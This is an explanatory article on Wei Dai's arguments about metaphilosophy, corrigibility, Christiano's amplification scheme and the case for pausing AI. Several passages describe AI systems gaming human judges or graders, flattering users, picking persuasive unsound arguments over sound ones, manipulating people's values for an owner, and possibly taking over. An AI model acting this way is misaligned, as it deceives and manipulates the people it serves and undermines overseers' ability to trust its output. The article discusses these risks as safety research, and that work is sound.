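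The last two routes came from other people and made Dai slightly more hopeful. Overall, he claimed that competition, poor coordination and human weakness make it hard to follow any of the five to the end without something going wrong. This is a judgement about likelihoods, and he put no numbers on it. It also assumes that philosophical questions have better and worse answers, which Dai wasn't sure was true in every field. In 2010 he thought that decision theory seemed to contain objective truths, but that in ethics such truths either do not exist or are much harder to find. More recently, he has listed among the risks of promoting philosophy the possibility that reflection is just a random walk through ideas outside some narrow domains.

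The second and third routes differ in what the builders understand. An engineer who wants a machine that adds can write down the rule for carrying digits, and anyone who understands the rule can see that it works for numbers of any length. Or she can train the machine on a million sums of three-digit numbers, hope it has learned to add, and use a calculator to check whether it works on ten-digit numbers. Dai called an AI of the first kind "white-box" and one of the second kind "black-box". Nobody knows an equivalent rule for philosophy, so the black-box approach looks more practical, but only human judgement is available to check the AI's answers. Dai has argued that an AI may find it easier to game that judgement than to make real progress.

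He also borrowed an idea from the theory of computation. The polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating steps of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them:

- level 1: there is an x that passes a quick test;
- level 2: there is an x that passes the test against every y;
- level 3: there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes the test come out right.

A working bridge design resembles level 1, since engineers can test it. A sound philosophical position is more like an x that survives every objection y, or an x for which every objection y has some reply z, and so on up the hierarchy, perhaps without end. In December 2018 Dai warned that several approaches to alignment would speed up intellectual progress of the kinds low in the hierarchy. If philosophy is high in it, or outside it, even an obedient AI would give people new powers faster than they learn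 to use them wisely. The hierarchy is only an analogy, because nobody has stated a philosophical problem precisely enough to place it at a level.

"Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy", which Dai posted on 10 February 2019, treats philosophy partly as the slow, general method people fall back on when their habits and instincts no longer fit the situation, which makes philosophy a fallible safety mechanism.

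### Human safety problems

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has designed to cause errors. In two posts that the LessWrong page *Human-AI Safety* dates to 13 and 16 December 2018, Dai argued that people probably have the same weaknesses, which he called human safety problems. A passage quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem* compares a person to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands", one that has passed safety tests on only a narrow range of inputs.

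Dai described two ways AI could corrupt people's values. In the first, an AI that is trying to help corrupts them by accident. It may give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or invent pleasures more addictive than any video game. It may also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In the second, someone else's AI deliberately changes a person's values to benefit the AI's owner.

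Dai's example of unfamiliar territory is a computer game whose player discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether he may switch it off, and whether it helps to save the game first, even if he never means to resume it. The answer might also be different if he can't save the game but can recreate the same creatures from a number that seeds the program, or if identical copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy. Human instincts about killing developed among beings who could not be saved, copied or restarted, so they give little guidance here. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe choice either, because if the creatures don't matter, he may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good.

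Now suppose he asks a helpful AI for advice, and the AI has learned to give whatever argument he finds most convincing. It considers 1,000 arguments, of which ten are sound. The most convincing sound argument has a 70 per cent chance of persuading him, and the most convincing unsound one has a 90 per cent chance, so the AI gives him the unsound one. It has no hostile purpose, and he is grateful for the advice. A rival's AI can deliberately run the same search, keeping only the arguments that lead him to do what its owner wants.

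Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacking AI can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the new values. A defending AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Its user could refuse all contact with other people, but then his moral thinking would suffer. People with simple values also have less to protect than people whose values are complex and uncertain.

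### How serious are the human flaws?

Some readers trusted instinct more than reflection. One gave the example of a person whose grand theory of society implies that he should kill a class of people, but who feels instinctively that killing so many is wrong. Dai answered that instincts are formed from a narrow set of cases, but he later came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, and so conceded much of the objection.

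A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley similarly defended reasoning, arguing that people can notice when they are in a strange situation and think explicitly, which has already worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai granted that the two faculties often catch each other's errors, but said that both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators had overcome both, and he expected the safeguard to work less well against a stronger optimiser. The examples show that values can be corrupted on a mass scale without AI, but not how much more an AI could achieve.

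Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise the parallel between people and machine-learning systems. One participant had already seen many discussions of the underlying problems, including in connection with Christiano's work, but agreed that treating them as machine-learning failures in humans was a productive way to explore them systematically.

His own proposal was to have the AI answer ultimately to idealised humans, such as brain emulations living together in a safe and familiar virtual world. Simulating them in full would take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from real people at first. If those people became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the idealised humans' wishes directly. The plan needs an AI that can tell when its teachers have been corrupted, which is close to the problem the plan is supposed to solve.

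In "Morality is Scary", published on 2 December 2021, Dai took a darker view of what people are like before any AI interferes with them. He sees human morality as, by default, a competition for status. People compete over some accidental feature of their society's values, and the competition magnifies it, sometimes to an absurd degree. He later gave the example of filial piety in China, which became so extreme that someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent was held up as a model. To the people competing, this feels like moral progress. If he is right, an AI that faithfully helps people pursue their values could magnify whichever values their group happens to reward.

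In a later discussion, a critic suggested that such extremes come from fear and coercion, and that more cooperative societies and less coercive habits of mind would greatly reduce them. Dai doubted this, arguing that people caught up in moral competition often take part wholeheartedly. The critic likened this argument to a dictator's claim that cheering crowds prove his country is content. Neither side had a way to measure hidden reluctance, and Dai's case rests on striking examples rather than a survey of how values change. Dai returned to status games in an interview with Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, where they discussed how such games distort decisions about AI.

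### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, offered the most developed alternative to Dai's pessimism. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is his proposal to train each AI to imitate a human who has help from copies of the previous AI. The loop runs as follows:

1. A human overseer, H, receives a question too hard to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones.
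2. Copies of the current AI, Aₙ, answer the smaller questions, and H combines their answers. This is amplification.
3. Engineers train a new AI, Aₙ₊₁, to give the same answers quickly and without the human. This is distillation.
4. The overseer now works with copies of Aₙ₊₁, and the loop starts again.

In short, Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). If H is asked whether a town should build a flood wall, H might ask one copy of Aₙ for the chance of a flood, another for the likely damage and a third for the cost of the wall. After enough rounds, the AI should be able to answer questions far too hard for any unaided person. The hope is that it stays safe because a human with safe assistants supplied every example it learned from.

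That hope depends on the overseer, who is vulnerable to the persuasive errors Dai described. A long message might contain an argument that corrupts whoever reads it. Christiano proposed giving each overseer only a small, isolated piece of the task, so that no single input is long enough to contain a sophisticated attack.

In April 2018 Dai objected that the remedy may remove the understanding the task needs. He used Christiano's example of translation. A translator knows far more than she can put into words, and she uses that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence in context. If one person sees only the word "bank" and another sees only "steep", neither will know that the sentence is about a river. Dai thought corrigibility works the same way. To help someone while leaving him in control, an assistant has to form a picture of him, guess what he means and balance his request against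 his deeper values. People can't reduce this skill to a set of rules, so a system that sees only fragments would become overly literal and might not notice its misunderstandings.

The system could try to learn the missing skill from people outside the loop, but the designer would face the same choice again. Large pieces of conversation risk corrupting those people, and small pieces leave out what they know. Dai concluded that he could see no clear way to learn corrigibility safely. His objection is strong because the safety measure itself would cause the failure, but how strong depends on how small the pieces have to be, which needs to be tested by experiment.

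### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepted that the system would lose some of the overseer's abilities when tasks were split up. He proposed splitting tasks anyway and letting the amplified system recover those abilities by learning from data and from human experts. For instance, it could learn to translate without any overseer knowing how.

He also thought that corrigibility demands less precision than Dai feared. In a passage that Dai quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Christiano compared two imperfect agents. An agent that pursues a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will probably build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent with the same distorted picture of those preferences at least knows that the overseer would want the picture to improve, so it helps to improve it. On this view, engineers only have to get "close enough",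 and the system will move towards the right behaviour, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside the rim.

If this reply is right, people could build a powerful AI before settling what is good, because the AI would keep them in control while they went on thinking about the question, and would help them think. Programming in a theory of value, by contrast, stakes the future on their first attempt at one.

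Christiano separated all this from the danger that technology outpaces philosophy. He wanted to solve "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. An AI could do that perfectly even if its operator's power outgrew their wisdom, but Christiano considered this a separate problem with its own remedies. People could study which pressures corrupt values, build AI systems that better help users clarify what they want, change institutions and default settings, or give wise people more influence. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and supported work on the problem. He described his disagreement with Dai as a mild, quantitative one about how important and tractable the various problems are. He worked on intent alignment because he had the most expertise there.

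The separation makes sense as a division of labour, but it does not remove Dai's worry that solving the first problem can worsen the second. An AI that obeys a confused operator carries out his confused instructions very efficiently. Christiano wrote that AI systems would eventually do most of the work on protecting human values and that "a lot of damage could be done" before then, which is the period Dai was worried about.

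Part of the dispute turned out to be about wording. Dai added a note to his April 2018 post saying that he had not used "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did. He had also been confused about whom the AI was supposed to obey, because Christiano's scheme has both an overseer who trains it and a user whom it serves. Christiano explained that the overseer, who might be a Google engineer, trains the system to work out what an agent should do to be corrigible to a particular customer, Alice. Dai replied that he had come to the same conclusion, but he doubted that "corrigible" was the right word, since Google's AI would not let Alice shut it down and would not tell her how to hack into a bank. Neither clarification answers his objection to small subtasks.

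### How wide is the basin?

In April 2022 Dai applied the basin argument to the human overseer. He argued that a person and a corrigible AI together form an agent, and that if people can be wrong about their own values, that agent has distorted values too. The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology. He may also have bad "metapreferences" (preferences that shape his future preferences), such as wanting advisers who never challenge him. A corrigible AI would respect this preference and flatter him.

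The case that such an AI is safe depends on there being a second broad basin, around the overseer's true values, so that he and the AI correct his errors over time. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with errors and recover, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage. Dai, who had found Christiano's argument persuasive, now thought that he and others should pay more attention to alternatives to corrigibility. This weakens the case for preferring corrigibility but does not show that either basin is narrow.

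One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that careful people would stay inside it. General principles of good thinking are harder to get wrong than particular moral views, and can expose errors in those views. Dai asked how careful humanity was likely to be when, on his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on metaphilosophy or metapreferences in relation to AI. The world workforce is about three billion, so this is the one-in-a-billion share of resources he quoted.

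Another reader defended Christiano, arguing that distorted values are an existential problem only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility guards against this. Dai replied that an overseer who dislikes hearing counterarguments can make his own errors permanent. With an AI that learns values, people might at least inspect the metapreferences it had learned and see that something was wrong. That advantage is speculative, since people would have to read the AI's values accurately and recognise a fault that many of them share.

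### Amplification and current training

More recently, Dai has asked whether current practice is evidence against amplification itself. He believes AI companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem, such as one in mathematics or coding, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If models that have learned from nearly all human writing could improve without limit by splitting up questions and combining the answers, companies would seem to need this training less. Dai wondered whether the problem is with the models, human reasoning or reasoning in general, since perhaps no reasoner can reach arbitrarily high ability through repetition alone.

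He put this as a question and acknowledged that his impression might be wrong. Companies may use checkable rewards only because they are cheap and work well, which would be little evidence of the limits of amplification. But the choice supports part of his 2018 warning, because this training works best where a program can check the answer, which no program can do for philosophy.

Christiano is alarmed too, though for a different reason. In November 2026 he said publicly that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is a failure of intent alignment, the problem he had chosen to work on, and it could cause disaster even if people's own values had no flaws.

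## The case for a pause and its critics, 2023–2026

Dai would want a pause even if every AI did what its operator wanted. On 11 October 2025 he wrote that without a long pause, "e.g. multi-decade", people would probably fail to solve at least one of several other problems. Deciding how to treat AI systems may require understanding consciousness. The economics of advanced AI may concentrate power in a way that nobody can remedy. Defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades, judging from metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

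Dai wants AI development to stop as soon as possible. He suggests that it stay paused until people know how to build AI systems that are aligned and also competent at philosophy and strategy. In the meantime, researchers would work on metaphilosophy and on AI's philosophical competence. Intelligence amplification would help, because each enhanced generation could speed up the work as it grew up. Dai leaves enforcement to others and says he is trying to coordinate with people working towards a pause, or at least to keep out of their way.

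### Will AI be worse at philosophy than at science?

Much of the case for a pause depends on a forecast that AI will improve more slowly at philosophy and long-range strategy than at mathematics, coding and science. Developers train models with huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has little of either. If the forecast is right, people's power will grow faster than their wisdom, as Dai warned in 2018.

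In "AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?" (January 2024), Dai compared philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which often had too many fingers even when the rest of the image was convincing. He later acknowledged that image generators had become much better at hands, though the leading models of early 2025 still could not count the fingers in an existing picture. The example now counts partly against him, since it shows that AI can catch up in an area where it lags, but a bad philosophical argument may be much harder to spot than an extra finger.

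Dai also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. A model may persuade people to accept unsound arguments, and may also convince them that their own bad ideas are good. He sees early signs of this in reports of chatbots that flatter their users or reinforce their delusions.

A critic of the 2024 post asked why models would not learn philosophical skill from the existing literature and from human ratings. The critic argued that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic accepted that training might reward answers that only look good, but said this problem affects economic policy too and did not see why philosophy needed special attention. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but if technology lets people make their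 values permanent, many may do so to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology, and nobody could undo that. On many of the critic's other questions, he said he was "pretty uncertain" and that the uncertainty left plenty of room for risk. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the lag will occur.

Others are more hopeful. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that AI could plausibly do good philosophy even though nobody can generally verify the answers. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the 2026 interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. His professional experience is some evidence, but he can recognise and discard ChatGPT's bad suggestions. It is harder to say whether anyone could recognise an AI that was better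 at philosophy than every human. Forethought discussed this question in part of another podcast episode.

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai objects to the suggestion that AI need only lay out the arguments and let people judge them, because the tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies grows exponentially. If each argument has three replies, the tenth round contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Somebody has to choose which branches to explore, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Many people, faced with more material than they could read, would let the AI draw the conclusion for them.

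Dai himself noted in December 2025 that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, because philosophers, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for experiments. He was not sure what followed from this. The possibility is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast that philosophy will lag, unless the lack of experiments also makes philosophers' mistakes harder to expose.

### Is metaphilosophy too broad?

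In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described moving from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory and metaphilosophy, each time by asking where the previous subject came from. He estimated that at each step, 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had shared his interests did not follow. By his mid-forties he was making little progress alone and wondered why almost nobody had joined him.

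Dai described the views of four people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first aligned AI to gain a large lead, upload human minds and leave the philosophy to the uploads. Another had an unpublished method for making AI philosophically competent and was sure it would work, but was too busy to publish it. The third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to intent alignment. Dai thought this was far from "humanity has got this handled". He had considered funding a prize himself but leaned against it, partly because he thought ideas should attract attention on their merits.

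A commenter who was building a company called the concept "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy. The commenter also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, arguing that people reason badly in long abstract chains and need constant correction from reality. The commenter thought philosophers should therefore build institutions and learn from the failures, much as physicists build particle accelerators to test their theories.

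Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify and who had ever clarified any that way. The commenter answered that acting in the world had clarified their own values and decisions more than reading had. This is plausible, but clarifying one's own values is far from developing a theory of consciousness. Dai conceded that there may be no right way to do philosophy and wished more people would study that possibility. Another participant thought the work would then be more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to machines smarter than they are. The first commenter also wanted to buy time, but mainly to keep humanity alive for the next few years.

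A later critic objected that if Dai defines the problem so broadly that it has no solution, he can use it to justify a pause that requires large sacrifices, and he never has to show why people need to solve it. The critic thought philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value, largely through bargains between groups with different moral views. Someone else replied that the world could spare a few people to work on metaphilosophy as a hedge, and that narrowing the question too early would bring back the assumptions it is meant to test. That reply justifies a research programme, but a pause of several decades needs a much stronger case.

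The objection is also serious because it is unclear how anyone would know the work was finished. In response to a proposal for public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, Dai pointed out that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He thought solving this would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Few philosophical theories have come close to such agreement. In their 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether a good future needs it or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, the pause could be much shorter.

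### Pause now or later?

The most detailed exchange about timing took place under MacAskill's (2025) post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. MacAskill urged effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, to take on neglected problems such as AI welfare, AI persuasion and the concentration of power. Dai worried that this would create a group of people whose income and status depended on having good solutions, and who would therefore find it harder to admit later that the problems need a pause.

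MacAskill replied on 13 October that he favoured slowing AI down, and in particular pausing at around human level. But he objected to treating the problems as either solved or unsolved, and asked how much each extra month would help. If the value of a slowdown rises with the logarithm of its length, stretching a rapid burst of AI progress from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from one decade to two, because both double the time. The first is far easier to achieve. He suspected that the returns diminish even faster, since extra time doesn't help with a problem that is already completely solved.

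On 20 October Dai gave three reasons why a longer pause might bring growing returns, at least for a while. Enhanced people would join the work as they grew up. Society might also reach a threshold of good sense at which it finally made the right decision about AI, so the last bit of progress before the threshold would be worth a great deal. His remaining reason was that a good future may require people to solve several problems, and he offered a formula to illustrate it. Let the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years be

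f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of solving the problem, f(x), is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years, 88 after twenty and 94 after thirty, so each decade adds less than the one before. If people must solve four such problems, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of solving all of them is f(x)⁴, which is 6 per cent with no pause, 32 per cent after ten years, 59 after twenty and 77 after thirty. With four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

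The formula is only an illustration, and even in it the returns from a longer pause begin to diminish after ten years, but it shows where Dai and MacAskill differ. Extending the pause from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four problems by about one percentage point, while extending it from ten years to twenty raises it by 27 points. Most of that gap comes from Dai's assumption that the chance of failure takes a decade to halve. If AI assistance cut that time to a few months, MacAskill's short pause would achieve most of what Dai wants.

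Dai's separate argument for starting early is that some chances to improve the future exist only at the beginning. During a pause, people could persuade companies to build AI systems that take moral uncertainty seriously, and study how to make such systems safe. The first human-level AIs might then be competent and critical advisers rather than systems that do whatever their users seem to want. MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will have only about 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. Dai is similarly pessimistic, though reluctant to give a number, and was surprised that somebody with this view did not support what the campaigner Holly Elmore calls "Pause NOW".

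One participant thought a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would set a precedent and create the mechanisms for later ones, and that the AI systems built after it would be more useful for the work that matters. He granted that if the world has the will for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it. Neither of them had evidence on the political question of whether pausing once makes it easier to pause again.

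Another reader, Tristan Katz, asked MacAskill why he was optimistic about making advanced AI go well but pessimistic about delaying it. In April 2026 Michael Dickens argued that even a pause at human-level AI would need an international agreement, defined red lines and a way to track computer chips, so preparing for one should rank with the top causes on MacAskill's list.

### Legible and illegible problems

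On 4 November 2025 Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand, so they are unlikely to release an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release an AI without solving it.

Suppose leaders will release an AI once every problem they can see is solved. Problem A is that the AI helps users make weapons, which anyone can understand. Problem B is that it gives persuasive but mistaken moral advice, which the leaders don't recognise as a problem. Existing teams will solve A in year 4 and B in year 8. A new team could bring either date forward by two years, or it could explain B to the leaders instead.

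| What the new team does | A solved | B solved | AI released | Years in use with B unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 4 | 4 |
| Helps to solve A | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 2 | 6 |
| Helps to solve B | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 4 | 2 |
| Makes B legible | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more powerful, and that explaining illegible problems does more good than working on them directly. He came to this idea while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long asked for more philosophers in the field. A reader suggested that Carlsmith could make illegible problems legible to Anthropic's staff, and Dai agreed that this was a good point.

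The argument depends on leaders waiting to release the AI. One critic doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If the leaders in the example release the AI in year 3 whatever happens, helping to solve A means that at least one problem is fixed in time, while explaining B changes nothing, so the better choice is the opposite of what Dai advises. The truth is probably in between, since companies fix some visible faults before a release and ignore others.

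The same critic wondered whether problems are often illegible because they matter less, in which case Dai would be sending scarce researchers into "fruitless navel-gazing". Another reader worried that the usual fixes for legible problems make the hidden ones worse. The reader's main example was training on human ratings, which can remove obvious faults while rewarding whatever the raters like. Dai himself mentioned a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem to learn how to solve a less legible one.

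Readers asked for examples, and five days later Dai answered with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. His list includes the likely advantage of attack over defence, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for philosophical competence in any AI that helps with safety research. The list ends with the problem of illegible problems itself. Writing it left him with "some hopelessness" about ever making all of these problems clear to the relevant people. He hoped that future AI advisers might understand them, but many of the problems are philosophical, and he expects the advisers to lack the philosophical competence they would need.

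### Yudkowsky's influence and the missing philosophers

Dai blames some of this neglect on Yudkowsky's early influence. He thinks the field inherited a plan to race to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, along with a "gung-ho attitude" to very hard philosophical problems. He admits that he may not have argued hard enough against that attitude, because he enjoyed having a community that took his work on decision theory seriously. He also credits Yudkowsky with now trying hard to change the plan.

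In December 2025 Dai argued that MIRI's plan was bad even before anyone knew how hard alignment would be. In his view, a small team working fast and in secret would have relied on its own theory of ethics, overlooked illegible problems and put a few people in a position to seize enormous power. It would also have put other people at risk without their consent. He thinks it was lucky that the team's designs fell so far short, because he believes that if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had "a high chance of destroying the world".

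A partial defender of Yudkowsky separated his attempt to build an AI from his publicity about the danger. The defender granted that the publicity probably sped up AI, for instance by helping DeepMind's founders meet an investor, but argued that it also created the field of alignment and that Dai himself had called for more warnings in 2004. The defender also doubted that DeepMind ever saw MIRI as a competitor, and thought any other project, even an international one, would have had most of the same faults. That last point supports Dai's case as much as Yudkowsky's, since it is a reason for nobody to build the AI yet.

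A researcher on the theory of AI disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that people should try both to ban unfriendly AI and to solve alignment as fast as possible, because even the best governance only buys time. In the researcher's view, academic philosophers had struggled because they lacked the right tools, and theoretical computer science now makes their problems tractable. UDT shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. Dai produced a precise theory by treating agents as programs, but he now doubts that it answers the questions he began with.

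Dai still wants professional philosophers involved. In 2025 the only one he knew of who worked in alignment or closely with its researchers was Amanda Askell of Anthropic, and Carlsmith's move has since added another. He compared the companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He added that the companies' position is worse, because physics has settled results that engineers can learn and ethics doesn't. Perhaps companies avoid philosophers because professional ethicists have a poor record in medicine, where they helped to block trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID. If so, Dai would take it as a sign that civilisation isn't ready for advanced AI, not as permission for the companies to improvise.

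He is also puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe still put it at around 10 per cent. One philosopher told him there was little demand for such work in the field, and that researchers would probably not use it unless its author found the right people and persuaded them to take it seriously. More philosophers would therefore achieve little unless the companies changed how they decide what to release.

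### If no pause comes

Some of MacAskill's proposals do not need a pause. Developers could train AI to work on the neglected problems months sooner than they otherwise would, check models for hidden loyalties that could help someone stage a coup, and arrange for leaders to hear what the AI systems find. Dai thought this training could backfire if the AI learned to game its human judges. He also asked what would happen if leaders could not, or should not, trust the results.

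Will Aldred, who was considering a grant programme on these problems, agreed that a pause would be best. In December 2025 he also set out the case for handing philosophy over to AI, without saying that he held this view himself. On this view, if AI systems match the best human philosophers on familiar questions, there is no special reason to expect them to do worse than people on unfamiliar ones, and they work much faster. The people who will make the decisions are also not the best philosophers, so Claude may already reason better, and start from better values, than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public.

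Dai replied that different AI systems may give different people very different answers, and wondered what answers Musk gets from Grok about philosophy. He did not dispute that some AI systems reason better than some leaders. But leaders choose which system to consult, and the owner of an AI company can change his own company's system.

Aldred also asked what Dai would do with $1 billion of AI labour if no pause came. Dai replied on 22 December that he had recently concluded people are "really terrible at strategy" as well as philosophy. Without a pause, he thought, an AI's strategic competence might matter more than its philosophical competence. He meant strategy at the highest level, since companies will train AI to carry out concrete tasks anyway. He would first ask such an AI what he should ask it and how else he should spend the money. The AI might also help persuade leaders and the public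 to listen. But good strategic advice is as hard to check as good philosophy, and Dai gave the same warnings about trust and misuse.

Dai has listed several dangers of raising philosophical competence. For example, people might discover that the arguments for a socially useful belief are weak, and abandon the behaviour it supports. One reader, who thought the risks were small compared with the benefits, answered that people could keep a norm simply because it is useful. Dai replied that this does not always motivate them as strongly. Another reader feared that people or AI systems would begin to explore hazardous ideas before they were wise enough to handle them. Since 2012, Dai has regarded metaphilosophy as the AI-related subject he could work on that is least likely to cause harm.
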